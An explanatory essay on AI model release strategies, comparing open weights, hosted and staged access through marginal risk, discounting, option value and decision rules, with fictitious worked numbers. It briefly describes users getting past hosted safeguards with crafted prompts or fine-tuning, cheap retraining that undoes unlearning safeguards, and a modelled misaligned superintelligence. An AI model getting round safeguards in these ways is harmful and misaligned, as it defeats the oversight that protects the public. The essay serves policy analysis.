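# Comparing AI release options when harm timing and benefit size differ

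## The options a developer chooses between

An AI release decision is a developer's choice, after training a model, about who may use it and on what terms. The options differ largely in who has access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests from there, publish them for anyone to download and run, or choose one of several arrangements in between. The choice affects how much good the model does, how much harm it does, and when the harm occurs.

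Researchers divide this range differently. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven. Many of these levels reflect small differences in technical access, such as the difference between a chat window and an interface for programmers. A comparison of harms and benefits can use a shorter list of five release options, because the most important factors are who can access the model and whether the developer can withdraw it.

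| Release option | Who gains access | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Employees, sometimes a few outside experts | Use on its own systems | Yes |
| Restricted access | Users the developer has vetted | Requests and accounts, if it hosts the model | Yes, if it hosts the model |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders, then the public | Same as restricted access until the window ends | Until the window ends; after that it depends on what follows |
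| Guarded general access | Anyone who signs up, behind safeguards | Requests and accounts | Yes, for one user or for everyone |
| Open weights | Anyone able to download and run the model | Almost nothing | No |

### How firm each option is

Internal use reaches the fewest people but gives them the deepest access. Outside customers send metered, logged requests. Employees, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), may be able to rewrite the standing instructions that steer the model, change which tools it can use and let it direct other AI systems with very little human oversight. Internal use also lacks the public scrutiny that often pushes companies to fix visible problems. It can be temporary or permanent, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes, so it isn't always a short stage before launch. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal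 Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, under limited outside oversight. Internal use therefore carries some risk, even though the developer can switch the model off.

It can also fail if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of this as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The thief would have roughly what an open release gives everyone.

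Restricted access has a similar weak point. A developer that hosts the model can revoke accounts, but Solaiman notes that the developer cannot fully see whether approved users share their screens or passwords. When approved users receive the weights themselves, the restriction works only if every one of them keeps their copy private. Solaiman considers gating unreliable in that case, but still useful as a barrier.

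Developers use a defender-first window because defence usually takes longer than attack. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on release timing, a defender must build and test a patch, while an attacker only has to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Giving both sides the same model on the same day therefore speeds up the attacker more. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) states that a window is useful only if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere. If defenders need four months and the window lasts three, their protection will not be finished when the window closes.

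How much control a developer keeps after the window depends on how the window ends. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a release that began with vetted security partners, moved to hosted access and ended with the full weights. Z.AI could have stopped at either of the earlier steps, but it cannot undo the release of the weights.

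Guarded general access opens the model to the public while the developer keeps it on machines it controls. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the developer can then authenticate users, limit how fast they send requests, block them and shut down misuse. It can also repair a fault for everybody at once. Some users still get past the guards with cleverly worded prompts or by training the hosted model further on their own data. Honest users have to send their data to the developer, and the model underneath their product may change without notice. Withdrawing the model would cut them off along with the abusers, and it would not stop a competitor who had already trained a substitute on the model's outputs.

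A developer who releases open weights gives up nearly all of this control. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observes that the developer can neither rescind access to published weights nor moderate their use. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but people who have already downloaded the weights can pass them on. Safeguards inside the model do not hold up well either. Tse and colleagues report that retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge.

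Hardware costs still keep many people from running the largest open-weight models themselves. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more in early 2025. However, a well-funded team can strip the safeguards from a model and repost it for others. Default safeguards also deter some casual misuse, which is why Commey treats open weights with safeguards and open weights with almost none as separate policies.

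Opening a model is irreversible, but a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Waiting therefore has an option value, meaning the gain from being able to decide once more is known, and the developer has to weigh that gain against what is lost by waiting.

### When harm arrives, and whether it stops

Harm timing means how soon after release a harm occurs. Some harm comes at once, for instance when attackers use a new model to find software flaws that nobody has patched. Other harm, such as fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, builds up steadily because each month of access brings more victims. Late harm usually requires something else to happen first. Someone might remove the model's safeguards and circulate the altered version, or a flaw in a popular model might turn up in the many products that other companies have built on it.

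Late harm is hard to weigh in a release decision because the evidence for it tends to come late too. NTIA notes that most research on what models can do uses models that are already out, so evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release. This is a serious problem even for a hosted model, but the developer can partly remedy it by acting on what it learns, whereas it can do much less once it has released the weights.

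An irreversible loss is a harm that nobody can undo or stop once it has begun, even if the developer withdraws access. It can come early or late. If a hosted model helps someone start an epidemic, the disease will keep spreading even if the developer closes the account the same day. If the model helps a gang run a fraud, closing the account does not return the money already lost, but it may prevent further losses. The ability to withdraw a model is therefore much more useful against steady harm than against a single catastrophic event.

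Commey's model treats ordinary misuse as a flow that continues over time, and losses from an AI model's persistence after release as a one-time loss. The baseline applies the one-time loss only to open weights. Commey acknowledges that hosted models can also cause one-time losses, through a break-in at the provider, political capture or a failure that affects all users at once, and varies the assumption in later runs.

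Benefits differ mostly in size. A model far better than anything else available can do a lot of good in a year, while one that barely improves on its rivals can do little, whoever has it. Openness may add benefits that hosted access lacks. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to languages that commercial products neglect, doing research that needs the weights themselves, and using a model privately on one's own machine. Commey lets the benefit flow turn negative when a policy itself causes surveillance, dependency or exclusion.

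Delaying a release gives up part of its benefit. A hospital that gets a diagnostic model a year late loses that year's better diagnoses. Delay may also hold back harm, but only among people who cannot get a similar model elsewhere. To weigh a benefit this year against a loss several years off, analysts use a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce the weight of future benefits and harms.

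### Marginal risk

Every figure in such a comparison should count only what the release changes. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. For open weights, NTIA sets three conditions, which apply to benefits as well as risks. The effect must be larger than that of a closed model of the same kind, larger than that of less capable AI models and other technology such as internet search, and larger than what weights already in circulation allow. By this test, a model that repeats instructions any search engine returns adds no marginal risk. NTIA cautions that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one.

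How much risk a release appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several in use: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. In an invented example, a novice needs 100 hours to prepare an attack without AI, 40 hours with the best model already on the market, and 35 hours with the new one. The new model saves the attacker 65 hours compared with having no AI, but only 5 compared with the best existing model. Five more releases that each saved another 5 hours would cut the preparation time to 10 hours, though none would have looked alarming when compared with the models already on the market.

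This slow accumulation is the main worry about comparing models only with other models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which kind of baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with European transport rules, under which a new system must pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. That rule also depends on agreement about what already exists, and AI developers have no shared baseline.

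Competitors' models are the most contentious baseline. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company's stricter safeguards may barely reduce the total risk. But a company can rarely verify how capable the rival's model is or how weak its safeguards are. Williams and colleagues also note that two models with slightly different abilities may be more harmful together than either is alone. The argument for this baseline seems strongest for misuse by determined attackers, who need only one permissive model. It is weak for accidents such as bad health advice, which become more common as a model gains users.

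### Who decides

Solaiman wrote in 2023 that the organisations developing AI systems largely determined how to release them, and this is still the case in the United States in late 2026. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, while calling for tighter rules, pointed to their own voluntary decisions to pause the testing and release of some models.

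Inside a company, the decision may pass through risk committees and review boards before it reaches senior leadership or the board of directors. Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into three zones. The developer can release a green model with open weights, gives a yellow one a restricted or staged release, and withholds a red one until it has evaluated the model again.

Commey models a laboratory as maximising its profit minus the share of the harm that it bears itself. If that share is a fifth, the laboratory counts 50 units of harm to society as 10. It can therefore prefer an earlier or wider release than society would, even if it calculates correctly.

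Regulators have more say over what developers report than over the release itself. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the United States has no single comprehensive federal AI law. Charnock and colleagues cite California and New York laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as sources of private, periodic reporting duties that would cover internal use.

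In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House). According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials finalised the framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not publish it. Although the framework is voluntary, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

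A bill that two members of Congress introduced in November would go further. It would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and generally to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

### A worked example

In this example, a developer chooses among three release plans covering five years. The numbers are fictitious and in arbitrary units. Under "Open now", the developer publishes the weights immediately. Under "Window", defenders get access first, during year 1, and public release follows. Under "Restricted", only vetted users have access for all five years. Benefits and routine harms are assumed to occur at the end of each year.

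| Plan | Benefit in year 1 | Benefit in each of years 2 to 5 | Routine harm in each year | Late loss at the end of year 5, in the bad state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 10 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Window | 4 | 9 | 1 | 40 |
| Restricted | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The bad state has a 10% probability under every plan. The late loss occurs only in the bad state, while the yearly benefits and routine harms are the same either way. The late loss is irreversible, and it is smaller under "Window" because defenders have had time to prepare. All entries count only what the release adds to existing models and tools.

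Several simplifications favour one plan or another. The zero for "Restricted" depends on nobody stealing the weights and no approved user leaking them. One unit of harm cancels one unit of benefit, even though the people harmed may not be the people who benefit. The calculation stops after five years, so it leaves out the benefits of year 6 and any loss that takes more than five years to arrive.

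## Theory: weighing early harms against late ones

The plans in the worked example spread their benefits and harms over different years, so comparing them takes a rule for adding up amounts that arrive at different times. Economists use present value: they shrink a future amount to the sum that would count equally if it arrived today. At a discount rate of r per year, an amount X that arrives after t years has a present value of

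X / (1 + r)^t

The analyst discounts each harm or benefit for delay and, if it is uncertain, multiplies it by its probability. A plan's expected present value is its total benefits minus its total harms after these adjustments.

Because the discount compounds, a small difference in the discount rate r has a large effect over long periods. At 2% a year, a loss of 100 units 50 years from now counts as 37 today. At 10%, it counts as less than 1.

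### The example with and without discounting

Without discounting, "Open now" brings a net 8 units in each of five years, or 40 in total. A 10% chance of losing 100 reduces the expected total to 30. "Window" brings 3 units in year 1 and 8 in each of the next four years, or 35 in total, and its expected late loss of 4 reduces that to 31. "Restricted" brings 2.5 units a year with no late loss, or 12.5 in total.

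| Discount rate | Open now | Window | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 31.0 | 12.5 |
| 3% | 28.0 | 28.3 | 11.4 |
| 10% | 24.1 | 23.3 | 9.5 |

"Window" is better at discount rates of 0% and 3%, and "Open now" is better at 10%. The plans differ only in year 1, when "Open now" is 5 units better, and at the end of year 5, when its expected late loss is 6 units larger. They are therefore equal when 5/(1 + r) = 6/(1 + r)^5, which simplifies to (1 + r)^4 = 1.2, or a rate of about 4.7%.

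This switching point depends on when the harm occurs. If the late loss came after 20 years instead of five, a discount rate of just under 1% would be enough to make immediate publication the better plan. "Restricted" ranks last at every discount rate because it gives up more than half the benefit to avoid a loss that has only a 10% chance of happening.

### Whether to discount harms to people

The choice of discount rate can decide public policy. US agencies estimate the damage, in dollars, from each ton of carbon dioxide. That estimate fell to $7 or less during Donald Trump's first term and rose to $190 under Joe Biden. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes much of the change to the discount rate.

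Economists usually build the rate from two parts, with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = impatience + (growth rate of consumption × how fast extra consumption loses its value)

In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked 12 economists how to discount the effects of regulation on future generations. Cropper, Gollier and colleagues, who summarised the panel's views, report that its members agreed that this formula is a useful framework. The values to put into it still have to be chosen, and each is harder to defend when the future effect is an injury instead of a sum of money.

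Impatience means caring less about something only because it happens later. People feel this way about their own lives, but it is a weak reason to discount harm to someone else. A person poisoned in 2040 through misuse of a model suffers as much as a person poisoned that way next year.

Growth is a good reason to discount money. If people are twice as rich in 30 years, an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for people today, but it doesn't follow that a death will matter less. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) cites work by Hall and Jones, who argue that as societies get richer, extra consumption quickly loses its value while extra years of life keep theirs, so rich societies spend a growing share of their income on health.

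A war or disaster could also make a plan's later effects irrelevant. If the chance of this is 1% each year, an analyst can add about one percentage point to the discount rate. Few people object to this adjustment, but it is small, and the analyst has to avoid counting the same risk twice. Bostrom, for example, models the risk of death separately and so keeps it out of the discount rate.

The main argument for discounting lives at the same rate as money is about consistency. Suppose $1 million can save one life this year, or grow at 4% and save 1.04 lives next year. If a life saved later counts as much as one saved now, waiting is always better, so nobody ever spends the money. This argument applies to anyone who holds a fund and can choose when to spend it on protection. But a developer that publishes weights early isn't holding such a fund, and the people who gain from early access may not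 be the people harmed later.

These arguments support a fairly low discount rate for the late loss, and the published models of AI timing also use low rates. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use 4%, and Bostrom uses 3%, with 1.5% as a low case. "Window" stays ahead in the example at all of these rates. A company that required a 10% return on its investments and applied the same rate to harms would publish at once. If it applied 10% to the yearly benefits and routine harms but left the late loss undiscounted, "Window" would again come out ahead, by 21.8 to 20.3.

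Martin Weitzman's case for declining discount rates rests on uncertainty about the right rate. Freeman, Groom and Pizer credit him with proving that an uncertain but constant rate has the same effect as a known rate that falls over time. As Cropper, Freeman and colleagues explain in *Declining Discount Rates*, the calculation averages the discount factors, the fractions to which each possible rate shrinks a future amount. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability. Over five years the average factor matches a single rate of about 3.8%, close to the midpoint of 4%. Over 100 years it matches about 1.7%, because a 7% rate shrinks the distant amount to almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case.

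The 12 economists agreed that theory offers compelling arguments for a declining rate, and the UK and France already used declining schedules when Freeman and colleagues wrote. In a release decision, the effect of a declining rate depends on how long the harm lasts. It would barely change the five-year example, but it would add a lot of weight to a new disease that kept circulating for a century. The calculation also assumes that the size of the harm is unrelated to the rate. A catastrophe that stopped economic growth would break that assumption and justify an even lower rate.

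### The irreversibility effect

The analysis so far assumes that the developer decides everything on day one. Environmental economists have worked out the value of being able to decide again later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the loss of natural environments, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the case of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that even risk-neutral planners make irreversible decisions too often when they replace uncertain future values with their averages, a result known as the irreversibility effect.

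Under a fourth plan, "Learn first", the developer restricts access for a year and learns for certain whether the state is good or bad. It then publishes the weights if the state is good and keeps them restricted if it is bad. Assume that after publishing a year late, the late loss is still 100 and still comes at the end of year 5.

Year 1 brings 2.5 units. Each of the next four years brings 8 units in the good state, which has a 90% probability, and 2.5 in the bad state, for four-year totals of 32 and 10. The expected total is 2.5 + 0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 10 = 32.3, which is higher than 31 for "Window" and 30 for "Open now".

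Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for the gain from learning. It is the average value of choosing after finding out, minus the value of the best choice made on averages alone:

E[max(open, stay restricted)] − max(E[open], E[stay restricted])

E is the expected value. From year 2 on, publishing is worth 32 in the good state and −68 in the bad one, which averages 22. Staying restricted is worth 10 in both. A developer that had learned nothing would publish and expect 22. One that knew the state would publish only in the good state and expect 29.8, so the information is worth 7.8. Fisher shows that this difference is never negative. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, the difference is zero and nothing offsets the loss from delay.

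The year of restriction loses 5.5 units compared with publishing at once, so the net gain over "Open now" is 2.3. Economists have used the term "option value" both for the value of learning to someone who has already chosen to wait, which is 7.8 here, and for the net value of waiting, which is 2.3. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the two. The choice should be based on the net value.

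At a 10% discount rate, "Learn first" is worth about 23.7, slightly less than "Open now" at 24.1. The loss from the delay comes in year 1, so discounting reduces it only to 5.0. The lesson's value comes mostly from avoiding a loss in year 5, so discounting reduces it from 7.8 to about 4.6. The two plans are worth the same at a rate of about 8.1%. At 3%, "Learn first" is worth 29.3 and is still the best of the four.

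Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government that delays climate controls. The government avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming that builds up in the meantime may be permanent. Similarly, if a developer holds back a useful model, patients could die for lack of a better diagnosis, and those deaths would be as irreversible as any harm the release could cause.

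The effect may also be modest. The OECD describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forest in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much weight to give benefits to the rest of the world. In the worked example, too, raising the yearly benefit of open weights from 10 to 12 would add 10 units to "Open now" and only 7.2 to "Learn first", putting "Open now" narrowly ahead. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very reluctant to move consumption from one year to another.

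### Whether waiting teaches anything

"Learn first" rests on the assumption that a year of restricted access reveals the state perfectly, but some harms may appear only when many people use a model. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a two-period model of this possibility. If AI is harmful, the chance that a regulator notices during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the regulator learns nothing if no one adopts it.

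Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, with a 40% probability, a harm of 3. Adopting it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But full adoption in Gans's model is certain to reveal whether the harm exists, and if adoption is reversible, the regulator can then stop. The second period is therefore worth 1 with a 60% probability and 0 otherwise, which adds 0.54 on average after a 10% discount. This exceeds the first-period loss, so it is worth adopting AI to find out. If adoption is irreversible, the regulator cannot stop any harm it discovers. Gans finds that partial adoption can then be best, at a scale large enough to reveal something about the harm but small enough to limit the damage.

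This reasoning favours guarded general access as a way of learning, because a wide range of users try the model and the developer can still withdraw it. The developer would learn the most from open weights, including what people do once they remove the safeguards, but it could no longer act on much of what it learned. Restricted access reveals the least about harms that come from scale or from unvetted users. For example, giving a model to a hundred vetted security firms won't show how fraudsters would use it.

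Suppose that, in the worked example, the restricted year exposes the bad state only some of the time, and the developer publishes if it has seen no warning. "Learn first" then beats "Open now" only if the year catches at least 71% of bad cases, and beats "Window" only if it catches at least 83%.

False alarms also make "Learn first" less attractive. If the developer detects every bad case during the year but also gets an alarm in 7% of good ones, and acts on every alarm, "Learn first" falls just below "Window". At 12%, it falls below "Open now" too. Each false alarm loses 22 units of net benefit, and the good state is nine times as likely as the bad one, so even a low false-alarm rate can change the ranking.

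Real tests may be much less accurate than that. Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) includes safety tests that fail a system with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk of killing everyone would pass such a test four times out of five. These tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are still useful in the model, because the developer can launch early after repeated passes and hold back after repeated failures. Bostrom concludes that a developer should choose a rule for responding to evidence rather than fix a launch date in advance. "Learn first" is a simple rule of this kind.

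Other developers may not wait. If a rival publishes similar weights at the end of year 1, the developer's own decision adds little good or harm from then on, because the example counts only what its release changes. The developer has then given up 5.5 for information that would have been worth 7.8 but is now useless. "Open now" becomes the best plan once the chance of such a rival release passes about 30%. The developer's estimate of its lead over competitors can therefore matter as much as its estimate of the danger.

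### Timing models for adopting and building AI

Several recent models give more detailed results on when firms should adopt AI or when developers should build and launch more powerful systems. They don't cover whether or in what form to release a finished AI model, but the way their assumptions lead to their results also applies to release decisions.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely. In their numerical example, the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one. The best path is to adopt slowly at first and faster later, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

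In their model, a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. This is partly because damage grows along with the technology's power, and partly because fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little in comparison. This holds only when damages are large. When the harm in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

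Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and argues that their case for delay depends on it. Whether the assumption holds is partly an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the harm. Developers can study whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen in controlled tests, but they can hardly study its effect on jobs or elections that way.

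Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a single firm that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait for better models. Installing now earns money immediately but may tie the firm to a design that soon goes out of date. A pilot costs less and lets the firm learn something it can use later. Greater uncertainty about future models makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the firm can still decide against installing if progress disappoints, but it doesn't change the value of installing now.

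In one of Tewari's cases, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate installation −0.098. If the firm's system can absorb most later improvements instead of a fifth of them, immediate installation is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Delay is worthwhile when early commitment is rigid, and less so when rivals can take the firm's customers in the meantime. Tewari chose the numbers for illustration and works at an investment firm that may hold stakes in AI companies. In a release decision, the nearest equivalent of a pilot is restricted access, which is also worthwhile only if what the developer learns is worth more than the benefit given up.

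A different economist, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that can pause its work on more capable AI and use the time for safety research. The value of one more month of pause is

(safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of the current model during that month

At the start of the 18-month period that Gan studies, a month's pause is very valuable because knowledge is easy to gain, the current model is fairly harmless, and most of the danger is still to come. By about month 16, a month's pause does more harm than good, because the laboratory would spend it exposed to a dangerous model with little of the period left to protect. In the baseline, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

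The best date to pause changes if early lessons become outdated. If half of the safety knowledge no longer applies as models advance, and research on stronger models is up to three times as productive, the best time to pause is month 9, but this lowers the risk only slightly, to 27% instead of the 30% from pausing at once. Gan represents a rival only as a 12-month limit on delay. The inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan does not present them as estimates. For a release decision, the useful part is the structure, which implies that a year of caution is worthwhile only if what the developer learns still applies to the model it eventually releases.

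In Bostrom's model, discounting has the opposite effect from the one in the worked example. A misaligned system might kill everyone at launch, while the gain comes later, because medicine might extend the average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. A higher discount rate reduces the value of those extra years and so favours a later launch. But if life would also be much better from the first day after launch, a higher rate can favour an earlier one. Discounting favours options with early benefits and late harms, which for open weights often means immediate publication.

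In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that the best delay is often a few months or years. It is shortest when safety research moves either very fast or very slowly, because fast research soon removes the need to wait and slow research makes waiting pointless. In the online version, he warns against fixating on the specific numbers. The results count only people alive today. If future generations also counted, a permanent catastrophe would weigh far more heavily against an early launch.

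## Theory: rules for choosing under uncertainty

The calculations so far assume a 10% probability of the bad state, but a developer with a new model rarely has good grounds for such a number. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules that require different amounts of knowledge. This section applies them to the worked example without discounting, starting with the rule that requires the least.

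### Removing dominated options

An option is dominated if it is no better than another on any axis and worse on at least one. A developer can find dominated options by ranking the options on each axis, without estimating probabilities or deciding how much benefit would offset a given harm.

| Plan | Total benefit | Total routine harm | Late loss in the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 50 | 10 | 100 |
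| Window | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Restricted | 15 | 2.5 | 0 |

None of the three plans is dominated, because the plans with more benefit also have more of both kinds of harm. A fourth plan, "Idle year", would be dominated. In this plan, the developer leaves the model unused for a year, gives defenders no access, and then publishes the weights. It has a benefit of 40, routine harm of 8 and a possible late loss of 100. "Window" has the same benefit and less harm of both kinds, so the developer can drop "Idle year" without further analysis.

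In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) report that nearly all researchers agree decision-makers should remove dominated options if checking for them takes no time or resources. There is no similar agreement about how to choose among the rest. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

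Removing dominated options therefore seldom settles a decision, and it can mislead if the list of possible states is wrong. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that too short a list makes good options look dominated, while too long a list fails to eliminate bad ones. If the developer left the bad state off its list, "Open now" would have the highest net benefit in the only state left, so the other two plans would look dominated.

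### Worst cases and regrets

A developer that is willing to subtract harms from benefits and can list the possible states can draw up a table of payoffs, even if it cannot say how likely each state is.

| Plan | Payoff in the good state | Payoff in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Open now | 40 | −60 |
| Window | 35 | −5 |
| Restricted | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Under the maximin rule, the developer chooses the plan whose worst payoff is highest. That plan is "Restricted", with a worst payoff of 12.5.

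The rule's weakness is that it considers only the worst case. If the late loss under "Window" were 25 instead of 40, its worst payoff would be 10. A developer following maximin would still choose "Restricted", giving up 22.5 units in the good state to gain 2.5 in the bad one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, finds that decisions based on maximin are often too conservative.

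Minimax regret also uses the payoff table but compares each plan with the best one available in the same state. The regret of plan c in state s is

(highest payoff of any plan in s) − (payoff of c in s)

The developer finds the largest regret of each plan and chooses the plan for which it is smallest.

| Plan | Regret in the good state | Regret in the bad state | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
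| Open now | 0 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Window | 5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Restricted | 27.5 | 0 | 27.5 |

Under this rule, the choice is "Window". Its payoff is fairly close to the highest in both states, though it is the highest in neither. Unlike maximin, this rule counts the benefit lost by choosing "Restricted" in the good state.

Climate economists use minimax regret when they have several models and no agreed way to tell which is right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to 100 model structures from published work and ranks candidate policies by their largest regret.

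Minimax regret can also favour splitting a choice. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better. If giving everyone treatment A could lose up to 30 units per patient, and giving everyone treatment B up to 10, the planner minimises the largest regret by giving B to three quarters of the patients and A to the rest. The most the planner can lose is then 7.5 units per patient, whichever treatment is better. A developer offering hosted access could do something similar by admitting only a share of applicants, but a developer releasing open weights could not.

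The main technical objection to minimax regret is that the choice can depend on rejected options. Suppose the developer adds a "Defence only" plan, which uses the model solely to fix weaknesses in public systems. This plan yields 0 in the good state and 30 in the bad one. The largest regret of "Window" rises to 35, because it is now 35 units behind the best plan in the bad state. The largest regret of "Restricted" is still 27.5, so the developer switches from "Window" to "Restricted", even though it rejects the new plan and the danger has not changed.

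### States that may not belong on the list

Both rules give every listed state full influence, however far-fetched. Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0, meaning impossible, and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to 1, so the developer can change one without adjusting the others.

Under minimax regret, the developer multiplies the regrets in each state by that state's degree of membership. If the good state has a degree of 1, the developer chooses "Open now" once the bad state's degree falls below about 0.07.

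The same adjustment doesn't work for maximin. If the developer decides that the bad state is impossible and gives it a degree of 0, every plan has a weighted payoff of zero in that state. Zero is then each plan's worst payoff, so maximin ranks all three equally, even though "Open now" is clearly best in the only remaining state.

Dominitz and Manski also allow for a state that nobody has described, for which the developer only has to specify how much worse one plan could be than another. Suppose some unforeseen harm could leave "Window" up to 100 units behind "Restricted". Under minimax regret, the developer would switch to "Restricted" once the degree of membership of this unknown state passed about 0.28. Dominitz and Manski treat the precautionary principle, which favors a safe option when most surprises are likely to be bad, as a case of this kind. However, the developer still has to choose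 both the degree of membership and the maximum damage, with little evidence for either.

### Testing plans across many futures

The payoff table gives exact values, but the developer doesn't know these for certain either. Researchers at the policy institute RAND developed robust decision making for problems like this. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

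Analysts first agree with the people involved on the goals, the options and the uncertain inputs. They then calculate how each option performs under many combinations of those inputs, and look for the conditions under which an otherwise good option fails. Finally, they redesign the option to handle those conditions, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a planned response, and test it again. An early study of climate policy tested a carbon tax, a technology subsidy, both together and neither in 1,611 simulated futures. The tax and subsidy together performed well across a wide range of them.

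A small version for the worked example varies two inputs: the probability of the bad state (2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%) and the late loss under "Window" (20, 40, 60, 80 or 100). Each of the 25 combinations is one future. In each future, the developer calculates every plan's expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, and how far that value falls short of the best plan's.

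| Plan | Futures in which it is within 5 units of the best plan | Futures in which it is within 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Open now | 18 | 18 |
| Window | 23 | 17 |
| Restricted | 3 | 3 |

With a tolerance of 5 units, "Window" does well in all but two futures. In both of those, the bad state has a probability of 40% and the head start for defenders prevents no more than a fifth of the late loss. The developer therefore knows to check, before choosing "Window", whether defenders will finish their work in time. It could also make public release wait until they have finished.

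With a tolerance of 4 units, however, "Open now" does well in one more future than "Window". The count also depends on which futures the analyst includes, and a grid with more low probabilities would favour "Open now". Robust decision making is good at finding a plan's weak points, but its rankings still depend on these choices. It also needs a model that can calculate each plan's results, and running a poor model many times doesn't make it more accurate.

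### Using a range of probabilities

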